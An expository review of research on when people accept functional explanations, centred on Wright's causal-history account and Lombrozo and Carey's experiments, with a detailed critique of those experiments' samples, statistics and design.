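# When people accept that something exists in order to do something: experiments on causal history and functional explanation

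## What does it mean to say that a thing exists in order to do something?

A functional explanation uses what a thing does to explain why it exists or why it has some feature. "Hearts exist to pump blood" is an example. Philosophers and psychologists also call such explanations teleological, from the Greek *telos*, meaning an end or goal. A mechanistic explanation answers the same question by describing the process or parts that produced it. For example, people have hearts because tissue in the embryo forms a tube, which loops and divides into chambers. Both kinds of explanation can be true of the same thing.

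Most Western adults today accept the functional explanation of hearts but reject "rain exists so that plants can grow". Rain does make plants grow, so usefulness alone cannot explain the difference. Kelemen (1999), a developmental psychologist, points out that noses hold up spectacles and caves shelter bats, but adults do not think either fact explains why noses or caves exist. People's views about which things can be explained by a purpose have also changed over time. Aristotle thought that rocks fall in order to reach their natural place. Before the seventeenth century, Kelemen writes, many people saw the earth and its features as parts of a system that God had built for living things.

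In the 1970s the philosopher Larry Wright argued that a functional explanation is sound only if the effect it cites helped to bring about the thing being explained. *Functional explanation and the function of explanation* (Lombrozo and Carey, 2006) reports five experiments that tested whether ordinary adults judge functional explanations this way.

### The problem of time order

A heart has to exist before it can pump blood. Explaining the heart by its pumping therefore seems to make a later event the cause of an earlier one, but causes do not come after their effects. According to *Teleological Notions in Biology*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr counted this among the reasons why talk of purpose in biology remains controversial. Another was that such talk assumes a mind where there is none.

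In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) argued that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws together with conditions that held beforehand or at the same time. They applied this account even to actions that people take for the sake of something that has not happened yet. One of their examples is a crash in American cotton prices in the autumn of 1946. A large speculator in New Orleans feared that he held too much cotton and began to sell, smaller speculators panicked and followed him, and three exchanges had to suspend trading. The large speculator sold in order to be safer. What caused him to sell was not his future safety but his desire to be safer and his belief that selling would help, both of which he had before he acted. This explanation holds even if he never became safer. For actions, then, "in order to" is shorthand for an intention that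 exists before the action.

That answer doesn't work when nobody intended anything. Hempel and Oppenheim considered a species of butterfly whose colouring hides it from birds. Someone who says that the colouring exists to hide the butterfly might mean that the universe has a purposeful design, which no observation can test. Or she might mean only that the colouring helps the species to survive. Biologists can test that claim, but one cannot deduce from it that the butterflies have the colouring. Hempel and Oppenheim drew the same conclusion about red blood cells and the work they do with oxygen. They granted that looking for purposes had led biologists to discoveries, but denied that the purposes explained why the traits were there.

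This conclusion is unsatisfying, since "to pump blood" seems a perfectly good answer to why animals have hearts. The problem is the requirement that an explanation let us deduce what it explains. The philosopher Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, points out that people need their blood to circulate, and hearts circulate it, but we can't infer from those two facts that people have hearts. The need might go unmet, or something other than a heart might meet it.

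### Wright's two conditions

Wright dropped the demand. As Godfrey-Smith reads him, an explanation only has to cite something that rules out certain alternatives to what happened or makes them less likely, and which alternatives matter depends on the context. By that standard, a thing's effects can sometimes help explain why it is there.

Wright's two conditions for saying that a thing X exists in order to do Z are that X is there because it does Z and that Z is a consequence of X's being there. Godfrey-Smith remarks on how short this definition is. Philosophers in the 1960s were used to definitions of function with six lines and four variables.

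Rain makes plants grow, but it does not exist in order to do so, because its effect on plants is no part of why it falls. It falls because water vapour condenses into drops too heavy to stay up, and it falls on the open sea as well as on fields.

Designed things pass easily. A teapot has a handle because the potter expected a handle to let people lift the pot when it is hot, and it does let them. Here Wright's analysis gives the same result as Hempel and Oppenheim's, because the potter's intention supplies the "because". Lombrozo and Carey set beside the handle an accidental scratch on the spout. Suppose that the scratch turns out to be useful: the owner shares a kitchen and recognises her teapot by it. Recognition is then a consequence of the scratch, but the scratch is there because somebody knocked the pot against a tap. It is a lucky benefit, and the whole point of Wright's "because"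 is to keep lucky benefits apart from functions. (If the owner later stops a restorer from polishing the scratch out, because she finds it handy, then its usefulness has started to keep it there, and the case changes.)

Wright's account goes beyond the earlier answer because it can explain what eyes are for without requiring that anyone intended them. In some ancestral population, animals differed in how well they could sense light. Those that sensed it better found more food or escaped more predators, so they left more offspring, which inherited their more sensitive tissue. Over many generations eyes spread, and they kept working well because animals with poor sight did worse. Animals alive today therefore have eyes partly because eyes let animals see.

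This explanation also places causes before their effects. An animal has eyes because eyes of the same kind let its ancestors see before it existed, not because of what it will see tomorrow.

A thing's causal history is the process by which it came to be as it is. Wright called this history a *consequence etiology* when the thing exists or persists partly because of its effects. Natural selection produces such histories, and Lombrozo and Carey add learning by reward. They use *design etiology* for the narrower case in which someone also intended the thing to have those effects. The teapot's handle has a design etiology. The eye, if natural selection produced it, has only a consequence etiology. The scratch and the rain have neither.

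Critics soon found counterexamples to this brief formula, but after twenty years Godfrey-Smith judged that most later work on functions had in effect refined Wright's idea.

### When an explanation is sound and when people accept it

Wright asked the normative question of when a functional explanation is sound. Philosophers still disagree about the answer. Robert Cummins, for example, takes a part's function to be what it contributes to a larger system, whatever the part's history. Analyzing the concept cannot settle the descriptive question of when people accept such explanations. Lombrozo and Carey used Wright's conditions as a hypothesis about what people do.

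A person can follow Wright's rule and still accept a bad explanation because she has the history wrong. Someone who believes that a god raised the mountains to shelter the valleys has a design etiology in mind when she says that mountains exist to give shelter. Her mistake, if she is making one, is about where mountains come from. Another person might know exactly how mountains form and accept the same explanation only because shelter is useful. A researcher who records only that both people accepted the explanation cannot tell that their reasons differed.

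We have some reason to expect people of the second sort. Hempel and Oppenheim warned that because everyone knows purposes from their own conduct, an explanation that mentions a purpose tends to make people feel they understand, whether or not it explains anything.

Before 2006 most psychologists framed the descriptive question in terms of *domain*, the kind of thing being explained, such as an artifact, a body part, or a non-living natural object like a rock. Scott Atran, an anthropologist, proposed that humans have an innate mental module for thinking about living things, which includes the assumption that their features serve some function. Culture can then extend this assumption to artifacts. Frank Keil, a developmental psychologist, took thinking in terms of function to be a distinct way of understanding that children apply to both living things and artifacts from very early on. On either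 view, people should accept or reject a functional explanation according to the kind of thing it is about.

In one of Keil's experiments, children heard two reasons why a plant or an emerald is green. One reason was functional, and the other was that tiny parts mix to give the colour. Second-grade children preferred the functional reason for the plant and the tiny parts for the emerald. Kindergarten children leaned the same way, but not significantly. Kelemen objected to the wording of the functional reason, which used phrases such as being green "helps there be more of them". People talk about helping plants far more than about helping stones, so the children may have matched the phrase to a living thing without thinking about function.

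Kelemen argues that infants learn early that agents want things and use objects to get them. Children then extend this idea of purpose to the objects themselves, and where they have no other explanation, they treat natural things as though someone had made them for a purpose. Four- and five-year-olds told her that mountains are for climbing and clouds are for raining, even though she had let them answer that these things are not "for" anything. Adults assigned functions only to artifacts and the parts of living things. Kelemen thinks they nonetheless still have the childhood habit, since people who learn about natural selection often turn it into a story in which nature, or the animal itself, has a plan.

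If she is right, belief in a purpose should go with belief in a maker. Kelemen and DiYanni (2005), in *Intuitions About Origins*, tested this with 55 children at two London schools, aged around seven or ten. They asked the children why the first ever bird, river or thunderstorm existed and, in a separate task, whether someone or something had made it or it had just happened. The two sets of answers were related, which would not be expected if thinking about function were an innate habit independent of other kinds of explanation, as Atran and Keil suggest.

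Adults show something similar. Kelemen (2003), in *British and American children's preferences for teleo-functional explanations of the natural world*, reports that college-educated Americans answering open-ended questions gave functional explanations about twice as often as college-educated Britons (53% against 27% for animals, and 23% against 12% for non-living natural phenomena such as thunderstorms). People's ratings of their own religiosity helped to predict the difference.

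These correlations cannot distinguish Kelemen's view from Wright's, because anyone who believes that a maker gave a thing its purpose believes in a design etiology, and therefore in a consequence etiology too. Lombrozo and Carey note that Kelemen and DiYanni did not try to separate the two. The views make different predictions only about a thing whose effect helped to bring it about although nobody intended that effect. If people judge by Wright's rule, they will accept a functional explanation of such a thing, but if they require an intentional maker, they will reject it.

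### Why domain and history are hard to tell apart

Ordinary examples do not help much in choosing among these views. Kelemen compares a nostril with a cave. Adults think that the nostril is for breathing but that the cave is not for anything, even if animals live in it. Atran and Keil can reply that a nostril is part of a living thing and a cave is not. A follower of Wright can reply that breathing helped to bring nostrils about, whereas bats did not help to form the cave. Kelemen's account also fits an adult who believes that God designed the body and left erosion to form caves.

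The accounts agree here because things of the same kind mostly have the same kind of history. The features of artifacts usually come from design. Body parts come from natural selection or, believers would say, from a creator, and rocks and caves take their shape from processes in which usefulness has no role. People who know what kind of thing something is can therefore make a fair guess at its history, and Lombrozo and Carey suggest that they may use a thing's domain as a rule of thumb for doing so.

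The guess sometimes fails. The scratch belongs to an artifact but has no purpose. Some features of living things spread through genetic drift, the chance variation in how common a gene is from one generation to the next, and may never have benefited their bearers. Someone who judges by domain alone would treat the scratch and these features like the handle and the eye, but someone who judges by each feature's history would not.

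The experiments in which people chose between explanations had not tested whether their judgments depended on how a feature came about. Lombrozo and Carey observe that participants learned what kind of thing they were judging, but not how it got the feature. In one of Kelemen's studies, adults accepted that a prehistoric reptile had a long neck so that it could catch fish, but not that a rock was pointed so that animals would not sit on it. They may have been relying on the difference between reptiles and rocks, or on their assumptions about how necks and points come about.

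## Do people judge by a thing's causal history or by what kind of thing it is?

To separate the effect of causal history from that of kind, an experimenter has to tell people how a feature came about and vary this independently of the kind of thing that has the feature. Lombrozo and Carey did this in the first of their five experiments, using short stories about artifacts, parts of animals, and non-living natural objects. In every story the thing ends up with a useful feature, but how it gets that feature varies.

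In a design story, someone gives the thing the feature in order to get the useful effect. In a NICE ("non-intentional consequence etiology") story, the effect also helps cause the feature, but nobody intends it. In an accident story, the feature appears by mistake and its usefulness doesn't help cause it.

People who judge by domain should accept functional explanations of artifacts and body parts in all three kinds of story, and reject them for caves and rocks. Wright's rule allows functional explanations in the design and NICE stories, and a rule that requires an intention allows them only in the design stories. Lombrozo and Carey also considered that, because a person alters the thing in every story, readers might come to see all the things as artifacts and accept a functional explanation every time.

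### The stories

In one set of stories, Sally owns a canyon park where tourists picnic in the caves. The best caves are large enough to produce an echo.

In the design version, Sally enlarges all the caves so that they will echo more loudly.

In the NICE version, the tourists prefer the large caves because of the echo, but Sally doesn't realise this. She notices only that they prefer the larger caves, so she decides to enlarge all the caves.

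In the accident version, Sally enlarges the caves by mistake while reinforcing them to make them safer. The tourists love the larger caves because they echo.

In both the design and NICE versions, Sally would have left the caves alone if large caves had not echoed. In the design version, she acts on her knowledge of the echo. In the NICE version, the echo makes large caves popular with tourists, and that popularity leads Sally to enlarge the rest. She does so on purpose, but not for the sake of the echo. In the accident version, the caves would have become just as large even if they had not echoed.

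Lombrozo and Carey wrote matching stories for the other two domains. An engineer makes satellite dishes larger, and they become more sensitive. A genetic engineer produces cats with larger ears, and they hear mice better. A second set of nine stories is about hats, dogs' noses and dirt paths that glow in the dark, which helps drivers see people. The third set is about pointed spades and gophers' claws that damage the roots of weeds, and pointed rocks that birds can't perch on. With three histories, three domains and three sets, there were 27 stories.

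The participants were 36 Harvard undergraduates, who received sweets for taking part. Lombrozo and Carey replaced another eight who had not followed the directions. Each student read three stories, each with a different history, domain and set. For example, one student might read the NICE story about spades, the design story about dogs' noses and the accident story about caves.

### The five answers

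Students saw the question "Why are Sally's caves large?" below the cave story, followed by five possible answers in random order. They circled "y" for an answer if they thought it was true of the story and addressed the question, and "n" otherwise. They could accept as many answers as they liked. They then rated each accepted answer from 1 ("not at all satisfying") to 7 ("very satisfying").

The functional answer was "Because larger caves produce audible echoes". Lombrozo and Carey included the other four to check that people were following the stories:

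- "Because Sally enlarged them" is a mechanistic explanation, and it is correct in every version. In the accident story it read "accidentally enlarged them".
- "Because that's the way Sally wanted them" appeals to an intention. It fits the design and NICE stories, in which Sally means to make the caves larger, but it is false of the accident story.
- An answer about tourists going sightseeing is true but irrelevant. Accepting it would suggest that a student was judging truth alone and ignoring the question.
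- An answer about Sally disliking sandwiches has no support in the story and is irrelevant as well. Only someone who was guessing or agreeing with everything would be likely to accept it.

### What the students accepted

The table gives the percentage of students who accepted each kind of answer, with all three domains combined.

| Answer | Design | NICE | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | 86% | 50% | 17% |
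| Intention | 89% | 92% | 17% |
| Mechanistic | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| True but irrelevant | 11% | 6% | 8% |
| Unsupported and irrelevant | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last four rows show that the students understood the task. They nearly always accepted the mechanistic answer and seldom accepted an irrelevant one. They also noticed whether the person in the story had wanted the change.

Acceptance of the functional answer depended heavily on history. Lombrozo and Carey tested this with an analysis of variance, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. The ratio of the two, F, was 24.5 for history, far more than chance would normally produce (p < 0.01), and 1.5 for domain, which chance could easily produce (p = 0.24). They found no sign that history mattered more in one domain than in another. All three acceptance rates differed significantly from each other.

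The satisfaction ratings followed the same order. Students who accepted the functional answer gave it an average of 5.77 out of 7 in the design stories, 4.17 in the NICE stories and 3.83 in the accident stories. The last average means little because it comes from only six students. But the drop from design to NICE is informative because these students had all accepted the answer. The functional answer averaged higher than the mechanistic one in the design stories (5.77 to 5.28) but lower in the NICE stories (4.17 to 5.27). Average satisfaction with the functional answer did not differ significantly between artifacts (5.32), body parts (4.90) and non-living natural objects (4.87).

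The 17% acceptance of functional explanations for accident stories does not show that a minority of students think a lucky benefit explains a feature. The same number of students, six of 36, accepted that the person in an accident story had "wanted" the result, which the story contradicts. Some of them must have read the story carelessly or generously, and the same may be true of those who accepted the functional explanation.

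### Does everything in the stories count as an artifact?

When students knew how a feature had come about, they were not significantly more willing to accept a functional explanation for a hat or a cat's ear than for a cave. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people judge only by what kind of thing they are asked about.

A defender of the domain view can object that the domain never really varied, because a person made or altered everything in the stories. Sally's caves are large because she enlarged them. In another story, Carl makes a glowing isotope of an element found in dirt. A genetic engineer made all the animals. The students may have treated these things alike because they took them all to be artifacts.

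Lombrozo and Carey grant that this may be so, but reply that being an artifact is not enough for people to accept a functional answer. Students almost never accepted one when a hat or a tool had got its useful feature by accident. In the NICE stories they accepted it only about half the time, even though someone had made the change on purpose. Domain can't explain these differences, because hats and tools are artifacts in every story.

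This reply refutes the claim that the right domain is sufficient for people to accept a functional explanation, but it does not show that the right domain is unnecessary. If the students saw the enlarged caves as artifacts, then they judged no non-living natural objects, and people might still reject functional explanations of such objects whatever their history. Testing this would require a rock or a cave that came to have its shape partly because of what the shape does, without anyone's help, and it is hard to think of a believable example. The gap therefore matters little in practice for rocks, but it limits what we can learn from the experiment about domain in general.

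### How strong is the evidence?

Out of 36 answers for each history, the students accepted the functional answer 31 times for design (95% confidence interval about 71% to 94%), 18 times for NICE (34% to 66%) and six times for accident (8% to 32%). The intervals are calculated by Wilson's method, which suits small samples. The order of the three histories is fairly secure, but with so few answers the exact rates are uncertain, and the true rate for NICE stories could be close to a third or close to two thirds.

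The statistical test is also flawed because it treats the 108 answers as independent. Each student judged three stories, and some people say yes more readily than others, so three answers from one person are less informative than one answer from each of three people.

The differences between histories do not depend on the mistaken assumption, which we can check because every student judged one story of each type. Since 31 students accepted the functional answer for design and only six did for accident, at least 25 must have accepted it for design and rejected it for accident. We can't work out the exact number from the totals, so we assume the case least favourable to Lombrozo and Carey, in which 30 students accepted the answer only for design and five only for accident. A sign test, which counts how many people differ in each direction, still gives p < 0.001. The same worst-case calculation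 gives p of about 0.01 for design against NICE and about 0.02 for NICE against accident.

The stories raise a similar problem. Only four students read each of the 27 stories, so a few oddly worded ones could have shifted the percentages, and the analysis doesn't account for this. Liquin and Lombrozo's *Structure-function fit underlies the evaluation of teleological explanations*, a later series of experiments on functional explanations, used larger samples and a statistical model that accounted for some test items getting higher ratings than others.

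These results suggest that history affects acceptance far more than domain does, but they are much weaker evidence that domain has no effect. The gap in acceptance between design and accident stories was 69 percentage points. For domain, an F of 1.5 with 36 answers per domain means that the gap between the highest and lowest domains was roughly 15 to 20 points. A gap that size could easily be chance in so small a sample, but it could also be real.

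The experiment also cannot establish that history matters equally in every domain, since each combination of history and domain received only 12 answers. In *From artifacts to human lives*, Prinzing, Rose and colleagues (2024) found that the effect of a thing's original design differed substantially between domains. They studied purpose attribution, which means saying what a thing is for without claiming that this explains why it exists, so their result does not contradict Lombrozo and Carey's. It is still a reason not to assume that history has the same effect in every domain.

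### A missing kind of story

A more serious limit is that the NICE and accident stories differ in two respects. In the NICE story about the caves, the echo helps cause their size, and Sally enlarges them on purpose. Neither is true in the accident story. The rise in acceptance from 17% to 50% might therefore be due to the echo's causal role, as Wright's rule predicts, or to the change being deliberate. A reader who learns that Sally meant to enlarge the caves may be more willing to accept any sensible-sounding benefit as her reason.

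A fourth kind of story would distinguish between these explanations. Suppose Sally enlarges the caves to fit in more picnic tables. She knows nothing about echoes and the tourists have never mentioned them, but the enlarged caves turn out to echo and everyone is delighted. Sally made the change deliberately, but the echo did nothing to cause it. People who follow Wright's rule should reject the functional answer here as firmly as they do in the accident story. If about half of participants accepted it, the NICE result would no longer support Wright.

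The wording of the functional answer matters too. Students judged whether the caves are large *because* larger caves produce echoes, not whether they are large *in order to* produce echoes. The "because" version is an ordinary causal claim that is true of the design and NICE stories and false of the accident story, so a student could get the accident story right without thinking about purposes. It is also very close to Wright's first condition, that a thing is there because it does what it does, which makes it less impressive that people's answers agree with his rule.

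Still, the students can't have been checking only whether the causal claim was true. If they had been, and had understood the stories, nearly all of them would have accepted it in the NICE stories, but only half did. Perhaps some thought the claim didn't address the question, since "why are the caves large?" can be a request for more than one kind of information. Even fewer might have accepted an answer with "in order to", because the phrase suggests that somebody had an aim.

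### Would other people give the same answers?

Harvard undergraduates are an unusual group, and education seems to affect which functional explanations people accept. Casler and Kelemen (2008) compared two groups of Roma adults from one community in Romania to find out whether people stop explaining nature by purposes because they grow up or because they learn science. Liquin and Lombrozo, reviewing this and other work, write that adults without a Western education often accept functional explanations that scientists would reject.

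These differences alone don't count against the idea that people judge by history. As Lombrozo and Carey point out, two groups could apply the same rule and disagree only about where rocks and rivers come from. But the groups may instead apply different rules, with some people judging by domain or accepting anything useful. Experiment 1 removes disagreements about history by telling everyone the same story. Giving its stories to people with little schooling would directly test which is true, but nobody has reported doing so.

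An earlier result suggests that children may respond differently. In her second study of pointed rocks and similar things, Kelemen first told children about the physical process that forms non-living natural objects, without mentioning any purpose. Most of them still preferred functional explanations, and only the fourth graders showed any shift. If the children understood and believed her, they were not using history as the Harvard students did. But it is equally possible that they did not connect a general account of how rocks form with a question about why one rock is pointed.

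### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

No other researchers appear to have published a direct replication of Experiment 1, using the same stories and questions. FORRT's *Estimating the Reproducibility of Experimental Philosophy*, an entry in a catalogue of replication attempts, lists 39 studies that one large project set out to repeat, but not Lombrozo and Carey's. The same percentages appear in an earlier conference summary (Lombrozo and Carey, 2003, in *Teleological Explanation*), but they come from the same data.

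Lombrozo and Carey reused some of their NICE stories in later experiments with new participants. Acceptance of the functional answer was 53%, 58% and 72% when people were given no extra examples, so the middling figure for NICE stories was not a fluke of the first sample. They did not run the design stories again.

The closest independent support comes from *Teleology beyond explanation*, by Joo, Yousif and Knobe. They tested 800 adults online and registered their methods and analyses in advance. In one story, someone makes metal tubes as drinking straws, and later everyone in the town agrees to use them only as wind chimes. Some participants then rated, from 0 to 7, how much they agreed that the tubes are the way they are "so that" they can serve a certain purpose. Half the participants read a reversed story, in which the tubes began as wind chimes and became straws, so a difference in the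 ratings could not arise merely because the tubes suited one use better.

Across four such objects, people agreed more with the explanation when it named the original purpose (an average of 4.92) than when it named the new one (3.09). The design helps with two of the weaknesses in Experiment 1. The explanations used "so that", which expresses a purpose more plainly than "because" does. Also, someone made the tubes deliberately in both cases, so deliberate making alone cannot account for the difference, whereas the new purpose played no part in bringing the tubes about.

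An average of 3.09 is only a little below the middle of the scale, though, so people did not reject the new purpose as firmly as the Harvard students rejected lucky benefits. All four objects were artifacts, so the study did not test whether judgments differ by domain. The makers also intended the original purpose, so Joo and colleagues' result is equally consistent with Wright's rule and with one that requires an intention.

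## Will people accept a purpose that nobody intended?

In Experiment 1, students accepted the functional answer for 86% of the design stories but only 50% of the NICE stories, although the two rates should match under Wright's rule.

Lombrozo and Carey considered three reasons for the gap. First, some students may have lost track of the NICE story and failed to see that the effect caused anything. This would not count against Wright's rule, because the students would have applied it correctly to a story they had misunderstood. Second, some people may accept a functional explanation only if somebody intended the effect, as Kelemen's account suggests. Third, the process may have been too unfamiliar. People are used to others making things for a purpose, but few have come across a park owner who copies a popular feature without finding out why it is popular.

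### Did the students miss the causal role?

Experiment 2 tested whether misunderstanding was the cause. Each of the 32 participants, who were Harvard undergraduates and summer school students, read two NICE stories, one about gophers and one about hats that glow in the dark. In the gopher story, Fred, a genetic engineer, sells gophers that eat weeds. His customers tend to buy the ones with pointy claws, because the claws damage weed roots as the gophers dig. Fred "does not realize that pointy claws allow gophers to damage weed roots". He notices only that gophers with pointy claws sell best, so he gives pointy claws to all his gophers.

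The students first judged the same five kinds of answer as in Experiment 1. They then marked several counterfactuals, or statements about what would have happened if something had been different, as true or false. The important one was that if gophers with pointy claws didn't damage weed roots, Fred probably wouldn't have given such claws to all the gophers. This is true in the story, because customers preferred the claws for damaging roots, and that preference was Fred's reason for copying them. A student who marked it false had probably missed the causal role of the effect.

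Each student also judged a second counterfactual as a check. Half judged one that was plainly true (if Fred hadn't modified his gophers, they probably wouldn't all have pointy claws), and half judged an irrelevant one about Fred's taste for vegetables. All of them answered correctly.

If misunderstanding explained the low acceptance, most students who rejected the functional explanation should have marked the important counterfactual false. More students should also have accepted the functional explanation in the second story, because the counterfactual after the first story had drawn attention to what they had supposedly missed.

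The students judged the counterfactual true 81% of the time but accepted the functional explanation only 53% of the time. The percentages and test statistics that Lombrozo and Carey report are enough to work out how the 64 pairs of answers (32 students, two stories each) fell:

| | Judged the counterfactual true | Judged it false |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the functional explanation | 31 | 3 |
| Rejected the functional explanation | 21 | 9 |

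The 21 answers in the bottom left are a problem for Wright's rule. In each, a student agreed that Fred would probably not have chosen pointy claws if they had not damaged roots, but still rejected "Because the pointy claws damage weed roots" as an answer. Students accepted the functional explanation in 60% of the 52 cases where they judged the counterfactual true, which is still well below 86%.

Acceptance also did not rise for the second story. Of the 32 students, 28 gave the same verdict on the functional explanation both times. The totals imply that 15 accepted it twice, 13 rejected it twice, three accepted it only for the first story they read, and one accepted it only for the second, so only one student switched to accepting the explanation after answering the counterfactual questions. The students weren't guessing, since guessers would have given the same verdict twice only about half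 the time. The middling acceptance rate for NICE stories seems to come from a split between people who accept the explanation and people who reject it.

### Necessary but not sufficient

Lombrozo and Carey conclude that an effect's causal role is not enough for people to accept a functional explanation, but may well be necessary. Only three of the 32 students accepted the explanation while denying the counterfactual.

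That number is weak evidence that the causal role is necessary. Most students judged the counterfactual true whatever they thought of the explanation, so few could have accepted the explanation and denied the counterfactual. If the two judgments had been unrelated, we would expect about six such answers. The difference between three and six could easily be chance, and Lombrozo and Carey found no statistically significant relationship between the judgments for either story. The accident stories in Experiment 1, where only 17% accepted the explanation, are better evidence.

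The case against sufficiency also has a weakness. A student who has not followed the story still has an even chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly. If the 12 "false" answers were guesses, then about 12 of the "true" answers were too. That would leave 40 of the 64 answers (63%) from students who understood, not far above the 53% who accepted the explanation. Misunderstanding could then account for most of the gap between design and NICE stories.

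That assumption is extreme, though, because it requires more than a third of the answers to come from people who could not follow a four-sentence story, even though all of them had answered the check question correctly. Experiment 2 therefore makes it unlikely that misunderstanding explains the whole result, but does not rule it out. A better experiment would tell students that Fred would not have chosen pointy claws if they had not damaged roots, and then ask whether they accept the explanation.

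### Eyes that people bred and eyes that evolved

To tell whether people object to the lack of a designer or to the oddness of the process, an experimenter needs a familiar process that nobody directs. Natural selection fits, and artificial selection, in which people choose which animals breed, makes a good comparison because it is also familiar but involves an intention. If people require a designer, they should accept functional explanations more often for features that people bred than for features that evolved. Lombrozo and Carey suspected that acceptance depends instead on the *generality* of the process, the degree to which it follows a pattern we can expect to recur. If so, people should readily accept functional explanations for both kinds of feature.

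Experiment 3 tested this question with a new group of 36 students from Harvard and other selective universities. Each student read one story, with 18 reading about artificial selection and 18 about natural selection. One pair of stories was about the purple-frocked lemur, a small primate in Madagascar that hunts bugs at night. In the artificial version, anthropologists fear that the lemurs will die out because they are bad at catching bugs in dim light, so they breed the ones with the largest eyes. In the natural version, lemurs with larger and more sensitive eyes caught more bugs, lived longer and left more offspring. In both versions, today's lemurs have very large eyes. The other pairs were about a fish whose dark blue colour hides it and a bird whose sharp beak helps it peck at worms.

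The functional answer was "Because large eyes are better for catching bugs". Fourteen of the 18 students (78%) accepted it after the artificial selection version of a story, and 17 of 18 (94%) after the natural selection version. The difference is not statistically significant, and it is in the opposite direction from what we would expect if people required a designer. Those who accepted the answer were about equally satisfied with it, with average ratings of 4.64 out of 7 for artificial selection and 5.18 for natural selection.

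The students had understood whether anyone intended the lemurs to have large eyes. All 18 in the artificial group accepted that the lemurs had them because the anthropologists wanted it, and nobody in the natural group did. No one in either group accepted that the lemurs themselves had wanted large eyes.

Neither the natural selection stories nor the NICE stories contain anyone who aims at the effect, yet acceptance was 94% for one kind and 50% for the other. Comparing separate experiments is risky because the participants and stories differ, but chance alone would produce a gap that large only about two times in a thousand.

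Only one of the 18 students who read about natural selection rejected the functional answer. In Experiment 2, students who recognised the causal role of the effect still rejected the explanation 40% of the time. If they did so because 40% of people require a designer, about seven of the 18 should have rejected the functional answer too, and the chance of one or fewer doing so would be roughly 0.1%. Lombrozo and Carey took the results to suggest that generality, not the presence of a designer, explains why people hesitate over NICE stories.

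### Did the students really do without a designer?

With groups of 18, an experiment would detect a difference between true acceptance rates of 95% and 75% less than half the time. But the designer view predicts higher acceptance for artificial selection, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 8 percentage points in favour of artificial selection to about 40 in favour of natural selection. A designer might therefore add a few points to acceptance, but probably not the 36 points that separate the design stories from the NICE stories.

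Students in the artificial group were also less willing to accept the mechanistic answer, that lemurs with bigger eyes produced more offspring (67% against 94%). Lombrozo and Carey suggest that it may have sounded awkward because it left out the anthropologists. The functional answer left them out too, so its 78% acceptance rate may be too low. The design stories in Experiment 1 are perhaps a fairer comparison, and their 86% rate is still no higher than the rate for natural selection.

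A more serious worry is that the students were repeating what they had learned at school. They had probably never heard of this lemur, but they had surely heard that animals have certain features because those features help them survive. Someone who knows that biology teachers accept such answers might circle "yes" without thinking about how the eyes came about. The accident stories in Experiment 1 are evidence against a blanket habit of this kind, since they included cats' ears and gophers' claws. But a genetic engineer had made those animals, and students may not have treated them as ordinary biology. A third lemur story could test this, with large eyes that spread by genetic drift and only later turn out to be good for catching bugs. If nearly everyone still accepted the functional answer, we would know that they were repeating a learned phrase rather than responding to the causal history.

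The hardest worry to answer is that the students read an intention into natural selection. Nobody accepted that the lemurs had wanted large eyes, but that rules out only the crudest version of the mistake. *Students’ “teleological misconceptions” in evolution education* describes subtler versions, using a population of green and brown beetles that becomes entirely brown after some generations in a brown habitat. One person might think that Nature or God wanted to preserve the beetles and so caused the mutations that turned them brown. Another might think that the beetles changed because they needed to. Both have a kind of design in mind, although neither believes that a beetle wished to be brown. None of the answers in Experiment 3 mentioned Nature, God or a need, so people with either view could have chosen the functional answer, as could those who understood natural selection.

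Rose's *Mentalizing Objects* turns this worry into a general theory of how people think. It argues that people look for intentions by default, even in events that involve no agents, and that they treat any sign of order as a sign of agency. In one experiment it describes, a plant protects its leaves with a toxin, but the mechanism that controls the toxin releases too much and kills the plant. Participants were more inclined to say that the mechanism caused the death if they had read that it released the excess "intentionally" rather than "accidentally". This shows that people will go along with talk of intention in a plant when an experimenter offers it, but it doesn't show whether they would supply the intention themselves on reading that sharp-eyed lemurs left more offspring.

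Rose's theory could still fit Experiment 3. Readers of the gopher story are told that Fred knows nothing about the roots, which makes it hard to imagine that he intended the effect, but readers of the natural selection story are not told that nobody planned the lemurs' eyes. People who require an intention would therefore have a reason to reject the explanation of the claws but could accept the explanation of the eyes. Some people do believe in something that could have intended the eyes, such as a creator or, as Liquin and Lombrozo note, Mother Nature. An experimenter could check by asking people, after the lemur story, whether anything had meant the lemurs to have large eyes. If people who answered "no" still accepted the functional explanation, Rose's theory could not explain why.

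### The case for giving intention a special place

Joo and colleagues draw a different conclusion from Sally's caves. They suggest that people find functional explanations most acceptable when someone designed the thing for the purpose the explanation gives. They don't claim that people require a designer, and they allow that people may explain the parts of animals by natural selection instead.

The experiment with drinking straws and wind chimes can't settle the matter, and neither can an earlier study by Chaigneau, Castillo and Martínez (2008), *Creators' intentions bias judgments of function independently from causal inferences*. Participants learned about unfamiliar artifacts that someone had created for one function but that people later used for another. They consistently rated the original function higher, but not because they thought the artifact performed it more efficiently. Their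 preference could still come from either the creator's intention or the causal role of the original function.

An original function can affect what people think something is for even when nobody intended that function. Prinzing and colleagues told participants about an alien called Pamvir, whose large ears were produced by natural selection. Some participants read that the ears had emerged in order for animals like Pamvir to track others, and the rest read that they had emerged for something else. For body parts like these, an evolved function raised agreement that the part had that purpose by about two points on a seven-point scale. The effect of a manufacturer's design on judgments about artifacts was only slightly larger. But participants were judging what the ears are for, not why they exist, and the words "in order for" already implied that the ears had a purpose.

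Joo and colleagues suggest a better case, the wings of a heron, which evolved for flight but also help the bird to fish. They propose it as a test of how people attribute purposes, but one could also ask people why herons have wings. If people preferred flight to fishing as the explanation, and did not imagine that anyone had designed the bird, the causal role of flight in the wings' evolution would be enough to explain the preference.

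Both readings can currently account for most of the results. If generality is what matters, people should accept functional explanations of designed things and evolved traits, because both come from familiar processes, and hesitate over Fred's gophers. But we then have to assume that only about half the students found Fred's way of doing business too peculiar. If intention has a special role, design stories should do better than NICE stories, as they did, but the lemurs need a separate explanation, such as phrases learned at school or a hidden belief in a designer.

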